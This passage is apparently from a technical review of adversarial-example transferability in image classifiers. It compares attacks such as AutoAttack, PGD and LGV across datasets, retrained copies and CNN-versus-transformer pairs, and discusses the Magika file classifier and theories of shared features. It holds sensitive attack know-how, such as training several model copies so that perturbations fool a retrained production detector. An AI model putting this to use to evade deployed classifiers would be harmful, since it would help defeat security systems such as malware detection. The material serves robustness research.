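The second place on CIFAR-10 means little, because the top four attacks are within about three points of each other and close to the maximum. The source models may also have differed between attacks, and a better source could easily account for gaps of that size. The CIFAR-10 results do show that techniques for improving transfer were of little use on that dataset, since an attack without them already fooled the targets almost every time.

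AutoAttack left much more room for improvement on ImageNet. Admix, which mixes small amounts of other photographs into the image when computing the gradient, reached 71.09%. By the same conversion as before, its transfer rate was about 62%, compared with 36% for AutoAttack. Six of the eight other attacks did better than AutoAttack, and BIA was less than a percentage point behind it.

Part of the drop between the datasets comes from the budget, which was half as large for ImageNet. ILA's results on ResNet-18 in two papers give a rough idea of how much this matters, though the papers applied it to slightly different basic attacks. Against the same six designs, ILA averaged 74.66% at 8/255 in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* and 60.14% at 4/255 in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, a difference of about 15 points.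 AutoAttack's transfer rate fell by 60 points between the two datasets, about four times as much. ImageNet also has larger images, a hundred times as many classes and, in this study, a wider range of target models, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these differences.

Against defended targets, AutoAttack ranked sixth on CIFAR-10 and eighth on ImageNet when its images were made using undefended source classifiers. With the median defended source, it ranked fourth on CIFAR-10 and fifth on ImageNet.

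LGV was the main exception to the rule that source and target should match. When the source was the most robust defended CIFAR-10 model, LGV's images caused an error rate of 95.48% on undefended targets, compared with 19.67% for AutoAttack's. LGV trains its source further at a high learning rate before attacking it. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that this extra training, which includes no adversarial images, may undo the defence. If so, LGV's images effectively came from an undefended model.

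### Differences between targets

All the figures from the study are averages over 12 to 68 target models, which can hide large differences between targets. In the single-source tests on CIFAR-10, images from ResNet-18 at 4/255 fooled ResNeXt 58.61% of the time and PyramidNet only 12.82%. The average over the six targets was 43.51%, and only two of them had rates close to it. PyramidNet also resisted attacks designed to transfer. LinBP, which changes how the source computes its gradients, raised the average to 64.10% but reached only 27.44% on PyramidNet.

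One such target can change the conclusion a reader draws from a small study. Without PyramidNet, the average for ILA+PGD from VGG-19 would be 86% instead of 76%.

Fenaux and colleagues report a high average misclassification rate for the twelve undefended CIFAR-10 targets. Given that average, each target must have misclassified at least 59% of AutoAttack's images, even if the other eleven misclassified every image. None of the twelve can have resisted AutoAttack's images as well as PyramidNet resisted ILA+PGD.

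The other averages set no such useful limit. Across the 66 defended CIFAR-10 models, the mean rise of 1.59 points adds up to 105 points. That total could come from every model losing one or two points, or from two badly defended models losing about 50 points each while the rest lost nothing. A developer with one defended model cannot tell from the average which case applies.

An average error of 51.23% over 68 ImageNet models could also mean either that every target misclassified about half the images, or that half the targets misclassified nearly 80% and the other half made hardly more mistakes than on clean images. It is more likely that the error rate varied between models, because PyTorch's collection contains both convolutional networks and transformers, and several sizes of the same design. The 36% is thus a rate for a varied collection of networks, and an image may fool a network similar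 to its source model much more often than that.

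## Retrained copies of the same network

Training a neural network starts from random weights, and the software usually shuffles the training images too. Two runs of the same code on the same dataset, with different random seeds, produce networks with nearly the same accuracy but different parameters. Because the data and the architecture are identical, transfer between such copies shows the effect of chance in training alone. It should also be close to the most that an attacker with a single source model can expect. For that reason, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that established PGD, limited its main study of transfer to networks of one design, though with layers of different sizes.

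### One gradient step or several

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made the first such measurement on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained two copies of Inception v3 and attacked 1,000 random images with perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the usual limit. Their transfer rate counts only images that the source copy labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The ranges in the table cover both directions of transfer.

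| Attack | Error of the source | Transfer rate to the other copy | Error of the other copy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 65% to 66% | 56% to 58% | 52% |
| 20 gradient sign steps | 78% to 79% | 41% to 46% | 50% to 51% |
| 20 steps towards the least likely label | 99% to 100% | 13% to 15% | 32% to 35% |

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks transfer best, and suggested that iterated attacks overfit to the source's parameters. The last column supports this only for the attack aimed at the least likely label, which raised the other copy's error little more than ten points above its error on clean images. The two untargeted attacks raised the other copy's error by almost the same amount. The single-step attack has the higher transfer rate largely because it fooled the source on fewer images, probably the ones easiest to attack on any network.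 The iterated attack was also surprisingly weak, leaving its source with more than 20% accuracy, although AutoAttack can fool an undefended ImageNet network almost every time with a far smaller perturbation budget.

On CIFAR-10, the order was reversed. Mądry and colleagues used a residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide, with seven-step PGD attacks and a budget of 8/255. In every row below, the source and the target started from different random weights, and neither had a defence.

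| Source | Target | Target's accuracy, clean images | After one gradient step | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | 92.7% | 32.9% | 6.6% |
| Simple | Wide | 95.2% | 34.9% | 10.9% |
| Wide | Simple | 92.7% | 27.6% | 1.4% |
| Wide | Wide | 95.2% | 21.3% | 0.0% |

The transfer rate between the two simple copies, measured as the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, is about 93% for PGD and 65% for the single-step attack. PGD images made on one simple copy lowered the other's accuracy more than a single-step attack computed directly on it, which left 27.5% accuracy.

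The 0.0% is best read as "nearly all images fooled". PGD run directly on a wide network left it with 4.1% accuracy, and images that sometimes fail to fool the network they were made on are unlikely to fool a copy every time. The two measurements may have used different settings or different numbers of images.

Mądry and colleagues also report that larger networks are less vulnerable to transferred attacks, but among their undefended networks, attacks transferred more between the wide copies than between the simple ones. Their claim is based mainly on adversarially trained networks. PGD images from a similarly trained copy reduced the wide network's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2% and the simple network's from 79.4% to 57.7%. Relative to each network's accuracy on clean images, these drops are almost the same, at 26% and 27%.

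Adversarial training made a clear difference, as adversarial images from an undefended wide network lowered the defended one's accuracy by only 1.3 points. To look for the cause, the researchers compared gradients on MNIST. Two undefended copies had somewhat aligned gradients for the same digit, while gradients for random pairs of digits within one network were about as unrelated as random directions. After adversarial training with single-step images, the copies' gradients were much less aligned, and each copy resisted the other's adversarial images better.

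### Ten seeds per network

With only two copies, a high or low transfer rate might be due to chance. *TREND* used ten copies of each network, which gives 90 ordered pairs of source and target. The networks were a ResNet-18, a VGG-11 and a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. The paper ran the experiment with each of two optimisers, the routines that update the weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes larger steps where the gradient is larger, while Adam rescales the step for each weight separately.

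The table gives average transfer rates on CIFAR-10. The rates include only images that both copies labelled correctly before the attack and whose attacked versions fooled the source copy. PGD ran for 40 steps with a maximum perturbation of 8/255.

| Network and optimiser | PGD | Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 0$ | Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 30$ | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 89.9% | 3.9% | 82.9% | 5.5% |
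| ResNet-18, Adam | 98.2% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 3.7% |
| VGG-11, SGD | 58.6% | 6.3% | 95.1% | 15.8% |
| VGG-11, Adam | 51.8% | 1.9% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation, SGD | 83.0% | 3.4% | 86.8% | 5.3% |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation, Adam | 49.1% | 1.4% | 8.5% | 1.5% |

The transfer rates hardly varied from pair to pair. Their standard deviation was about one percentage point for PGD on the SGD-trained ResNet-18, and at most 4.3 points anywhere in the table. *TREND* concludes from this that initialisation plays no significant role in transfer. The small spread does show that one copy is about as good a source, or as easy a target, as another, but changing the seed still makes some attacks fail. Every image counted in the table fooled its source. For the SGD-trained ResNet-18, a tenth of the PGD images failed to fool a copy trained from another seed, as did 96% of the Carlini-Wagner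 images at $\kappa = 0$, which stop at the source's decision boundary.

Some of the differences between optimisers come from the attacks. On the Adam-trained VGG-11, PGD fooled the source on an average of 3,288 images, while the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled it on about 8,280. PGD probably succeeded less often because the cross-entropy gradient vanishes when a network is very confident. The 51.8% rate therefore describes a minority of the images, and APGD with the DLR loss might have produced a different rate on the rest.

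Something similar explains the collapse at $\kappa = 30$. To reach the required lead in the logits, the attack needed changes of average length 0.27 on the Adam-trained ResNet-18, compared with 0.99 on the SGD-trained one. The Adam-trained networks may well share as many adversarial directions as the SGD-trained ones, but the attack stopped at much smaller changes.

APGD produces almost all of AutoAttack's images from an undefended source, so the PGD column is the best guide to them. The 96% that Fenaux and colleagues' results imply for a dozen assorted CIFAR-10 networks is near the top of that column. It would be surprising if images from a single source transferred that well to other designs, because images from several of these networks transfer less well even to retrained copies of the same network.

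### Whether one particular image will transfer

An attacker can't tell from an average rate of 90% which images will fail. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that knowing this matters more than the average for anyone who can't risk a failed attempt, such as a person trying to pass an airport's face recognition. They tested whether such an attacker could predict if a particular image would fool a particular target model, even with full knowledge of the target's architecture, training data and training procedure.

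They trained 101 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their initial weights, and used one as the source and the other 100 as targets. For each of 100 test images, they computed 100 perturbations and tried each one on every target, a million trials in all. They used a version of HopSkipJump, sped up by giving it access to the source's gradients. The attack starts from a real image of another class and moves along the source's decision boundary towards the original image, and the finished images lie very close to that boundary. They ran a similar experiment on MNIST with a smaller convolutional network and 1,000 digits.

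| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average transfer rate, any wrong label | 8% | 36% |
| Average rate at which the target gave the same wrong label as the source | 2% | 23% |
| Standard deviation between perturbations of the same image | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation over all perturbations | 0.18 | 0.45 |

The 36% is high for an attack that stops at the boundary; *TREND* reports only 4% to 6% for such attacks on its SGD-trained ResNet-18. The starting point may explain the difference. A path that begins at a real photograph of a truck, for example, probably reaches the boundary in a direction that other networks also associate with trucks. In nearly two thirds of the successful CIFAR-10 transfers, the target did give the same wrong label as the source.

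The standard deviations show that transfer depended much more on the original image than on which perturbation the attack found for it. Katzir and Elovici take the large differences between images, and the rarity of perturbations that fooled every target, as evidence that prediction is practically impossible. Their own figures for CIFAR-10 point the other way. Let $p$ be the share of the 100 targets that one perturbation fools. The outcome is hardest to predict when $p$ is one half and certain when $p$ is 0 or 1, and $p(1-p)$ measures that uncertainty. Its average follows from the mean $\bar p$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$:

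$$\text{average of } p(1-p) = \bar p\,(1-\bar p) - \sigma^2 = 0.36 \times 0.64 - 0.45^2 \approx 0.03$$

The largest possible value is 0.25. An average of 0.03 means most perturbations fooled either nearly all the copies or nearly none. The published figures would fit, for example, if 39% of the perturbations each fooled 92% of the copies and the rest fooled none. Someone who knew $p$ for each perturbation and guessed the likelier outcome would be right more than 90% of the time. An attacker who can train one copy of the target can train several and estimate $p$ by testing each finished image on them.

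Katzir and Elovici tested a different kind of prediction by making matching perturbations on two source copies, with the same attack settings, and recording whether both succeeded or both failed against each target. The outcomes agreed in 80% of cases, but in only 27% when the researchers left out perturbations that had fooled no target from either source. This exclusion removes only cases of agreement, so the figure was bound to fall. The test also compares two different images, while an attacker would want to know how one finished image fares on several networks.

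The 27% is also hard to reconcile with the earlier average. The disagreements are 20% of all cases and 73% of those that remain, so both sources succeeded in at most 7% of all cases. The average transfer rate could then be at most about 17%, about half the 36% from the previous experiment with the same design. Either these two sources were much less effective, or the researchers counted agreement differently.

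Their argument is stronger when the attacker doesn't know what kind of model the target is. They tried the MNIST images on 100 random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, and the average transfer rate rose from 8% to 74%. The correlation between how often a perturbation fooled the networks and how often it fooled the forests was only 0.24, so trials on one kind of model didn't reliably predict results on the other. Some attackers would reject even a 90% chance of success, but those who lose little by failing and can try many images have no such reason to hold back.

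### A retrained file classifier

Retraining a public model with a new seed is an easy defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this defence works for Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify file types. Google had published the model with the same parameters that Gmail was using. The test set had 1,130 files, ten for each of 113 file types, and the researchers measured attack size as the number of bytes changed.

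Attacking a model directly succeeded about 90% of the time. Changes computed on one model and tried on another with a different seed succeeded 35% of the time with ten bytes changed. Some of that drop may come from the data, because the attacker's training files were similar to the defender's but not identical. The drop is larger than for PGD on most of the CIFAR-10 networks above, but the two aren't directly comparable, since this attack changes a few bytes by any amount while PGD changes every colour value slightly.

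The researchers recovered much of the lost success by training more copies and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Even one additional copy helped noticeably, and with many copies the success rate approached that of the direct attack. Google has since deployed a version in Gmail with a stronger defence, which also scrambles the input with a secret key.

### Why independent copies share weaknesses

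Before training, two copies share only their architecture, and the input changes that most affect their outputs point in unrelated directions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle. One might expect the copies' adversarial directions to align gradually as both learn to recognise the same objects.

BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, found that much of the alignment between two networks' adversarial directions can appear almost at once. In one experiment, BenShmuel trained two fully connected networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and measured the angle between their adversarial directions after every update, averaged over 100 test images. The angle fell from nearly 90° to less than 40° after a single update, which used 128 training images. Both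 networks' accuracy was still at chance level, 50%. One network's accuracy first improved at the third update, and the other's at the tenth. The effect also appeared in convolutional networks, on a pair of ImageNet classes, and when the two networks shared no training images.

The explanation starts with the first layer. Let $\theta_j$ be the weights that connect the pixels to unit $j$ of that layer. For a batch of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the gradient that updates these weights, and the gradient that an attack follows on an image $x$, are

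$$\nabla_{\theta_j} L = \sum_i a_{ij}\, x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_x L = \sum_j b_j\, \theta_j$$

where the numbers $a_{ij}$ and $b_j$ depend on the later layers. Each update is a weighted sum of training images, and each adversarial direction is a weighted sum of the $\theta_j$. If the first updates are large enough to swamp the random initial weights, the adversarial direction becomes a mixture of training images in both networks. Mixtures of photographs tend to resemble one another, even when the photographs are different. In BenShmuel's measurements, the first updates of two separate networks were about 74° to 76° apart on average, when random vectors would have been about 89° apart.

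Adam strengthens the effect because its first update moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small the gradient. SGD needs a higher learning rate to produce the same alignment. The difference in alignment may persist through training. For two convolutional networks trained with Adam on aeroplanes and cars, learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001 gave about the same final accuracy but very different angles between the copies' adversarial directions. BenShmuel suggests that the early updates steer both copies towards similar solutions. But the learning rate affects all of training, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the first few steps.

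The angles also exaggerate how well attacks would transfer, because BenShmuel subtracted every angle above 90° from 180°. Two opposite directions therefore count as perfectly aligned, even though a change that fools one network would make the other more confident in the right answer.

Early alignment needs no learning, but the finished networks also have to store what they learned in similar ways. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, examined this with a small artificial task. Each input holds evidence for seven classes, and the network must pass it all through two internal dimensions before choosing the class with the most evidence. It represents the classes as seven arrows in a plane. The arrows cannot all be at right angles, so evidence for one class also affects the scores of others, and an attack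 exploits this interference. To move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, the best change to the evidence for class $i$ is proportional to

$$v_i^\top (v_k - v_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the arrow for class $i$. Rotating all the arrows together leaves this product unchanged, so two copies can have entirely different parameters and still share the same best attack. What matters is which arrows are next to each other.

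The transfer rate depended largely on the structure of the data. Across 45 pairs of seeds, 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent, because each copy arranged its arrows differently. When the inputs were linked in pairs, 33% transferred. When classes with neighbouring numbers tended to appear together, nearly every copy arranged the arrows in the same circular order, and 98% of attacks transferred. In image transformers trained on four photograph datasets, including CIFAR-10, the pattern of interference between classes was also very similar across seeds, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. Stevinson and colleagues did not measure transfer between those transformers, but the similarity is consistent with the high PGD transfer rates between copies of other CIFAR-10 networks.

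Training on photographs therefore seems to constrain a network enough that changing the seed leaves most adversarial directions in place and mainly shifts the decision boundaries along them. When only the seed changes, nearly all adversarial images that end at the source network's nearest boundary fail to fool the retrained network, but often only a small share of those that PGD has pushed well past that boundary fail.

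## From convolutional networks to transformers

Most adversarial images that PGD finds for one network also fool retrained copies of it, but sometimes almost none of them fool a network with a different architecture, even when both networks classify the same dataset well. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each unit in its early layers responds to only a few neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and passes them through attention layers, which can combine information from every patch at once.

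### Low transfer between families

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, made the first large comparison of transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. They used eight undefended CIFAR-10 models. Four were vision transformers (ViT), including one hybrid that also contains a ResNet, two were large convolutional networks called Big Transfer models (BiT), and two were ordinary ResNets. The transformers and BiT models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of photographs, while the ResNets were trained only on CIFAR-10.

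For each pair of models, the researchers took 1,000 images that both labelled correctly, attacked one model with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and counted how many of the resulting images the other mislabelled. They limited the iterated attacks to ten steps to avoid overfitting the images to the attacked model. Each cell in the table gives the transfer rate for PGD and then for the momentum iterative method, which adds up the gradients from earlier steps instead of following only the latest one.

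| Source | Target ViT-B-16 | Target BiT-101 | Target ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 67.6%, 78.4% | 18.3%, 44.7% | 4.5%, 14.8% |
| BiT-50 | 1.5%, 10.9% | 14.1%, 51.4% | 2.2%, 9.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 2.1%, 9.0% | 3.1%, 11.8% | 71.3%, 87.2% |

The paper's text contradicts its captions about whether the rows or columns of its matrix represent the source models, but its worked examples show that the rows do.

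Adversarial images made with PGD on ResNet-56 fooled a deeper ResNet 71.3% of the time and a transformer 2.1%. The transformers are no harder to attack directly, since APGD reduced the accuracy of all eight models to 0.0%. Results on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, followed the same pattern, although images made on ResNets fooled the transformers more often, up to about 25% of the time.

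Mahmood and colleagues conclude that transfer is generally low between families and high within them. Their matrix shows that the use of convolution or attention does not fully explain transfer. BiT-50 and ResNet-164 are both convolutional, yet PGD images from BiT-50 fooled ResNet-164 hardly more often than they fooled a transformer. ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32 are both 12-layer transformers, with patches 16 and 32 pixels wide respectively. PGD images from ViT-B-16 fooled ViT-B-32 only 9.6% of the time, while those from ViT-B-32 fooled ViT-B-16 50.9% of the time.

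Pretraining may account for part of the gap between families. In a separate experiment, Mahmood and colleagues trained substitute models on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, using labels assigned by the target, and attacked the substitutes with the momentum method. Adversarial images made on a ViT-B-32 trained from scratch left a ViT-L-16 target with 92.4% accuracy, while those made on a ViT-B-32 pretrained on ImageNet-21K left it with 53.0%. The comparison is not quite fair, because a transformer trained from scratch on 5,000 images learns little and would be a poor source of attacks on any target. Even so, a shared architecture was clearly not enough for attacks to transfer well. Attacks from a VGG-16, a convolutional substitute, were slightly more effective than those from the transformer trained from scratch, leaving the ViT-L-16 with 84.4% accuracy, and they left a ResNet-56 with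 only 22.6%.

On ImageNet, with a budget of about 16/255, PGD images made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 57.8% of the time, BiT-50 22.2% and ViT-B-16 7.3%. PGD images made on ViT-B-16 fooled ResNet-50 21.0% of the time. The rate also depended on the attack. Images made with a single gradient step on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B-16 22.2% of the time, three times as often as PGD images.

Changes that fool both convolutional networks and transformers are common, although an attack on one model seldom finds them. Mahmood and colleagues looked for changes that would fool ViT-L-16 and BiT-101 together on CIFAR-10. Adding the two models' gradients with equal weights left the transformer with 94.9% accuracy and BiT-101 with 0.1%, presumably because BiT-101's much larger gradient determined the direction of nearly every step. They then included the transformer's attention pattern and tuned the weights to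 0.9998 for the transformer and 0.0002 for BiT-101, which left the models with 27.3% and 24.7% accuracy, respectively. The two error rates add up to 148%, so at least 48% of the images must have fooled both models.

### A stricter test on ImageNet

Five years later, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported even lower transfer rates. The study is mainly about defended models, but it begins with four undefended ImageNet classifiers. Wang and colleagues generated the attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. They used 500 images that every model in the comparison labelled correctly, and ran PGD for ten steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget.

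| PGD from ResNet-50 | Success on ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 100.0% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 100.0% | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 4/255, seven of the 500 images fooled ViT-B. ConvNeXt-B was about as hard to fool as Swin-B, which again suggests that the category "convolutional" is too broad to predict transfer. The zeros for targeted attacks are consistent with the 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues found ten years earlier with larger changes to the images.

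Wang and colleagues chose these conditions because they think the usual test of transfer, an untargeted attack at 16/255, inflates the rates. A change of that size can damage the picture, and several networks may then make mistakes without sharing any adversarial direction. Wang and colleagues therefore treat 4/255 as the main test. They use targeted attacks as a second check, because general damage rarely leads a network to one particular wrong label.

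As evidence, they used the same ResNet-50 to run six attacks designed to transfer. The strongest, OPS, had an average success rate of 71.9% at a budget of 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. This drop is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, because cutting the budget to a quarter would push fewer images across the target's decision boundary even if the models shared adversarial directions.

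Their own PGD results also count against the explanation. The PGD images had the same 16/255 budget but fooled the other networks only 6.2% of the time. Damage of that size can explain little of OPS's 71.9%, unless OPS damages images in a way PGD does not. The study did not test random noise within the same budget, which would have settled the point. The warning fits larger changes better, such as those in the tests by Liu and colleagues, where noise alone often fooled GoogLeNet. The practical case for 4/255 is stronger, because an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to keep the change small.

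### Why AutoAttack's rate is so much higher

Fenaux and colleagues tried AutoAttack images on 163 other classifiers. Their results imply a transfer rate of about 36% between undefended ImageNet models at the same budget of 4/255, roughly thirteen times the 2.8% for PGD from ResNet-50. Chance cannot explain the difference, because 2.8% of 1,500 trials has a margin of error of about one percentage point. But the two experiments differ in almost everything except the budget.

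| | AutoAttack, Fenaux and colleagues | PGD, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One or more of eight undefended models, possibly attacked jointly | ResNet-50 alone |
| Targets | 68 models from PyTorch's collection | ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B, Swin-B |
| Attack | Up to 100 steps of varying size, with some momentum | Ten steps of fixed size |
| Images | 5,000, including ones that the models mislabel when clean | 500 that every model labels correctly |
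| Transfer rate at 4/255 | About 36% | 2.8% |

The number of steps is an unlikely cause. In experiments by Su and colleagues, extra steps usually reduced transfer, so ten steps should have helped PGD. Momentum could increase transfer. In ImageNet tests by Mahmood and colleagues, it raised the ResNet-50 to ViT-B-16 transfer rate from 7.3% to 23.8%. But their attack kept all earlier gradients at full weight, while APGD gives the previous move a weight of only a quarter.

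Image selection can account for some of the gap. Images that every model labels correctly tend to be easy ones, and Ozbulak and colleagues found that confidently classified images transfer much less often. The conversion to 36% allows for images that the target already mislabelled, but not for the borderline ones that it only just got right. A rough limit shows how much this could matter. Let $f$ be the share of a target's correctly labelled images that would pass the stricter filter. Suppose 2.8% of those transfer and, as an extreme case, all of the others do. The overall rate is then

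$$0.028 f + (1 - f)$$

and it reaches 36% only if $f$ is no more than about 66%. The filter would have to remove a third of the images that a typical target gets right, and every one of them would have to transfer. A filter that strict is possible, since the seven networks of Ozbulak and colleagues all agreed with the correct label on only 19,025 of 50,000 validation images. Perfect transfer among the removed images is not plausible. Even in the tenth of images that the networks were least sure of, with a budget over nine times as large, 72.8% transferred.

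The targets probably matter more. PyTorch's collection contains many older convolutional networks, including whole series of ResNets, so several of the 68 targets must be close relatives of whichever models served as sources. None of Wang and colleagues' three targets is a close relative of ResNet-50. But for relatives alone to explain the average of 36%, they would have to make up about 60% of the pool, even if they were fooled 57.8% of the time and all other targets 2.8%. The 57.8% is the rate at which PGD images from ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 at 16/255, and the rate at 4/255 should be lower.

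That leaves the source model as a likely contributor. If Fenaux and colleagues attacked several of their eight source models jointly, the images were made to fool different designs at once. ResNet-50 may also be an unusually poor source for newer networks, since images transferred about three times as often from ViT-B-16 to ResNet-50 as in the opposite direction.

Testing whether the choice of targets explains the gap between 2.8% and 36% may need no new attacks. The 36% is an average over separate results for 68 targets, which probably include ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B because all three are in PyTorch's collection. If AutoAttack's images fooled these three only about 3% of the time, the choice of targets explains the gap. If the rate was close to 36%, the cause is the source, the attack or the images. Running AutoAttack on ResNet-50 alone, with the 500 images that Wang and colleagues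 used, would then measure the effect of the attack. Adding the other seven sources to that run would measure the benefit of a joint attack, and restoring the unfiltered images would measure the effect of selection. Until these comparisons are made, 2.8% is the better guide for an attacker who has one old convolutional network and wants to fool a modern one, and 36% is the better guide for an attacker with a good choice of sources and a varied set of targets.

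### Shared features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the best-known explanation of why some architectures share adversarial images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that adversarial changes exploit patterns that predict the correct label but are too faint for people to notice. Two networks that learn the same patterns will then make the same mistakes when an attack alters those patterns.

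They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

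A non-robust feature predicts the class, but a perturbation within the attack's budget can reverse its prediction. Suppose every photograph of a cat contained a faint texture that raised certain pixels by 0.02, and every photograph of a dog contained one that lowered them by 0.02. A classifier that measured this texture would always be right on unmodified photographs. But a budget of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by 0.031, which is enough to turn $+0.02$ into $-0.011$ and make the classifier label the cat as a dog. A dark ear that differs from its background by 0.5 would still differ by at least 0.43 after both had changed by the full budget. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the ear over the texture.

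To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong. They assigned each CIFAR-10 training image the next class in the list as its new label, then used targeted PGD to alter the image until an undefended ResNet-50 gave it that label. The changes had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, less than a third that of a change of 8/255 to every pixel value. They then trained a new network on the altered images with the new labels and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

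The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training images was paired with the wrong class labels, so a network that had learned it would have scored below chance. The useful information must have come from the small changes computed on ResNet-50. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds, the same procedure gave 64.4% accuracy.

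To test transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on this dataset of altered images and measured each one's accuracy on the ordinary test set. They also trained each architecture normally and measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled it. The adversarial images more often fooled the architectures that had scored higher after training on the altered images. The same held for targeted attacks, which counted as successful only when the classifier assigned the chosen label.

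This fits the explanation, but five data points are too few to rule out the possibility that some architectures are more sensitive to faint patterns of every kind. Those architectures would learn more from the altered images and would also be easier to fool, whichever network had produced the changes. Repeating the experiment with a different source network would help to distinguish the two explanations. The ranking of the architectures should change with the source if they share features with particular sources, but should stay much the same if general sensitivity is the cause.

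Not all adversarial changes have to be features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed changes that fool one network but are designed not to transfer. A network trained on those changes did not become a good classifier. This supports the link between useful features and transfer, and it also shows that an attack can fool its source network without changing anything another network relies on.

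The experiment predates vision transformers, but it could be repeated with them. If ResNets and transformers rely on different faint patterns, a transformer trained on the images altered using ResNet-50 should do badly on ordinary photographs, while another ResNet trained on them should do well. Pretraining could also matter under this explanation, because a network that has already learned features from ImageNet-21K may make little use of the ones that a ResNet learns from CIFAR-10. The explanation is consistent with the changes that fooled ViT-L-16 and BiT-101 together, since one perturbation can alter two sets of features at once.

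### Predicting transfer from similarity

If shared features cause transfer, a measure of how similar two networks are ought to predict it. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run the same images through both networks, choose a layer in each, and record how similar the layer's outputs are for every pair of images. This gives one table per network, $K$ and $L$. After centring both tables, so that their rows and columns average zero, they compute

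$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the two layers group the images in the same way.

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared CKA similarity with transfer among 20 convolutional networks from PyTorch's collection. They averaged the scores over layers and tried 14 combinations of attack and goal. The networks' similarity varied little, from 0.32 to 0.57. Using four kinds of correlation coefficient, they found no consistent relationship between similarity and transfer. AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets showed some signs of one, but the ResNets showed none. The high correlations for AlexNet mean little, because the success rates of adversarial images made using it differed by only seven percentage points across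 the other networks. A second score, which Klause and Bunzel designed to compare only layers at similar depths, predicted transfer no better.

They had more success with a decision tree that predicted the transfer rate from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For the Carlini-Wagner attacks and for attacks that do not use gradients, its mean squared error was close to zero. But the rates for the Carlini-Wagner attacks had a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points, so always guessing the average would also give a mean squared error close to zero, about 0.0009. The number of layers also largely identifies a network, so the tree could have learned an average for each target without using similarity.

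The success rates look inverted. Klause and Bunzel report 46% for untargeted PGD, 75% for targeted PGD and 92% for DeepFool, yet DeepFool's images stop at the source network's decision boundary and seldom fool even retrained copies of that network. The figures make far more sense as the target networks' accuracy on the attacked images. DeepFool would then have caused errors on 8% of images and untargeted PGD on 54%. This would reverse the paper's conclusion that larger networks are more vulnerable to transferred attacks. It would not change the strength of the correlations, because the researchers compared absolute values, and swapping success for accuracy changes only the sign.

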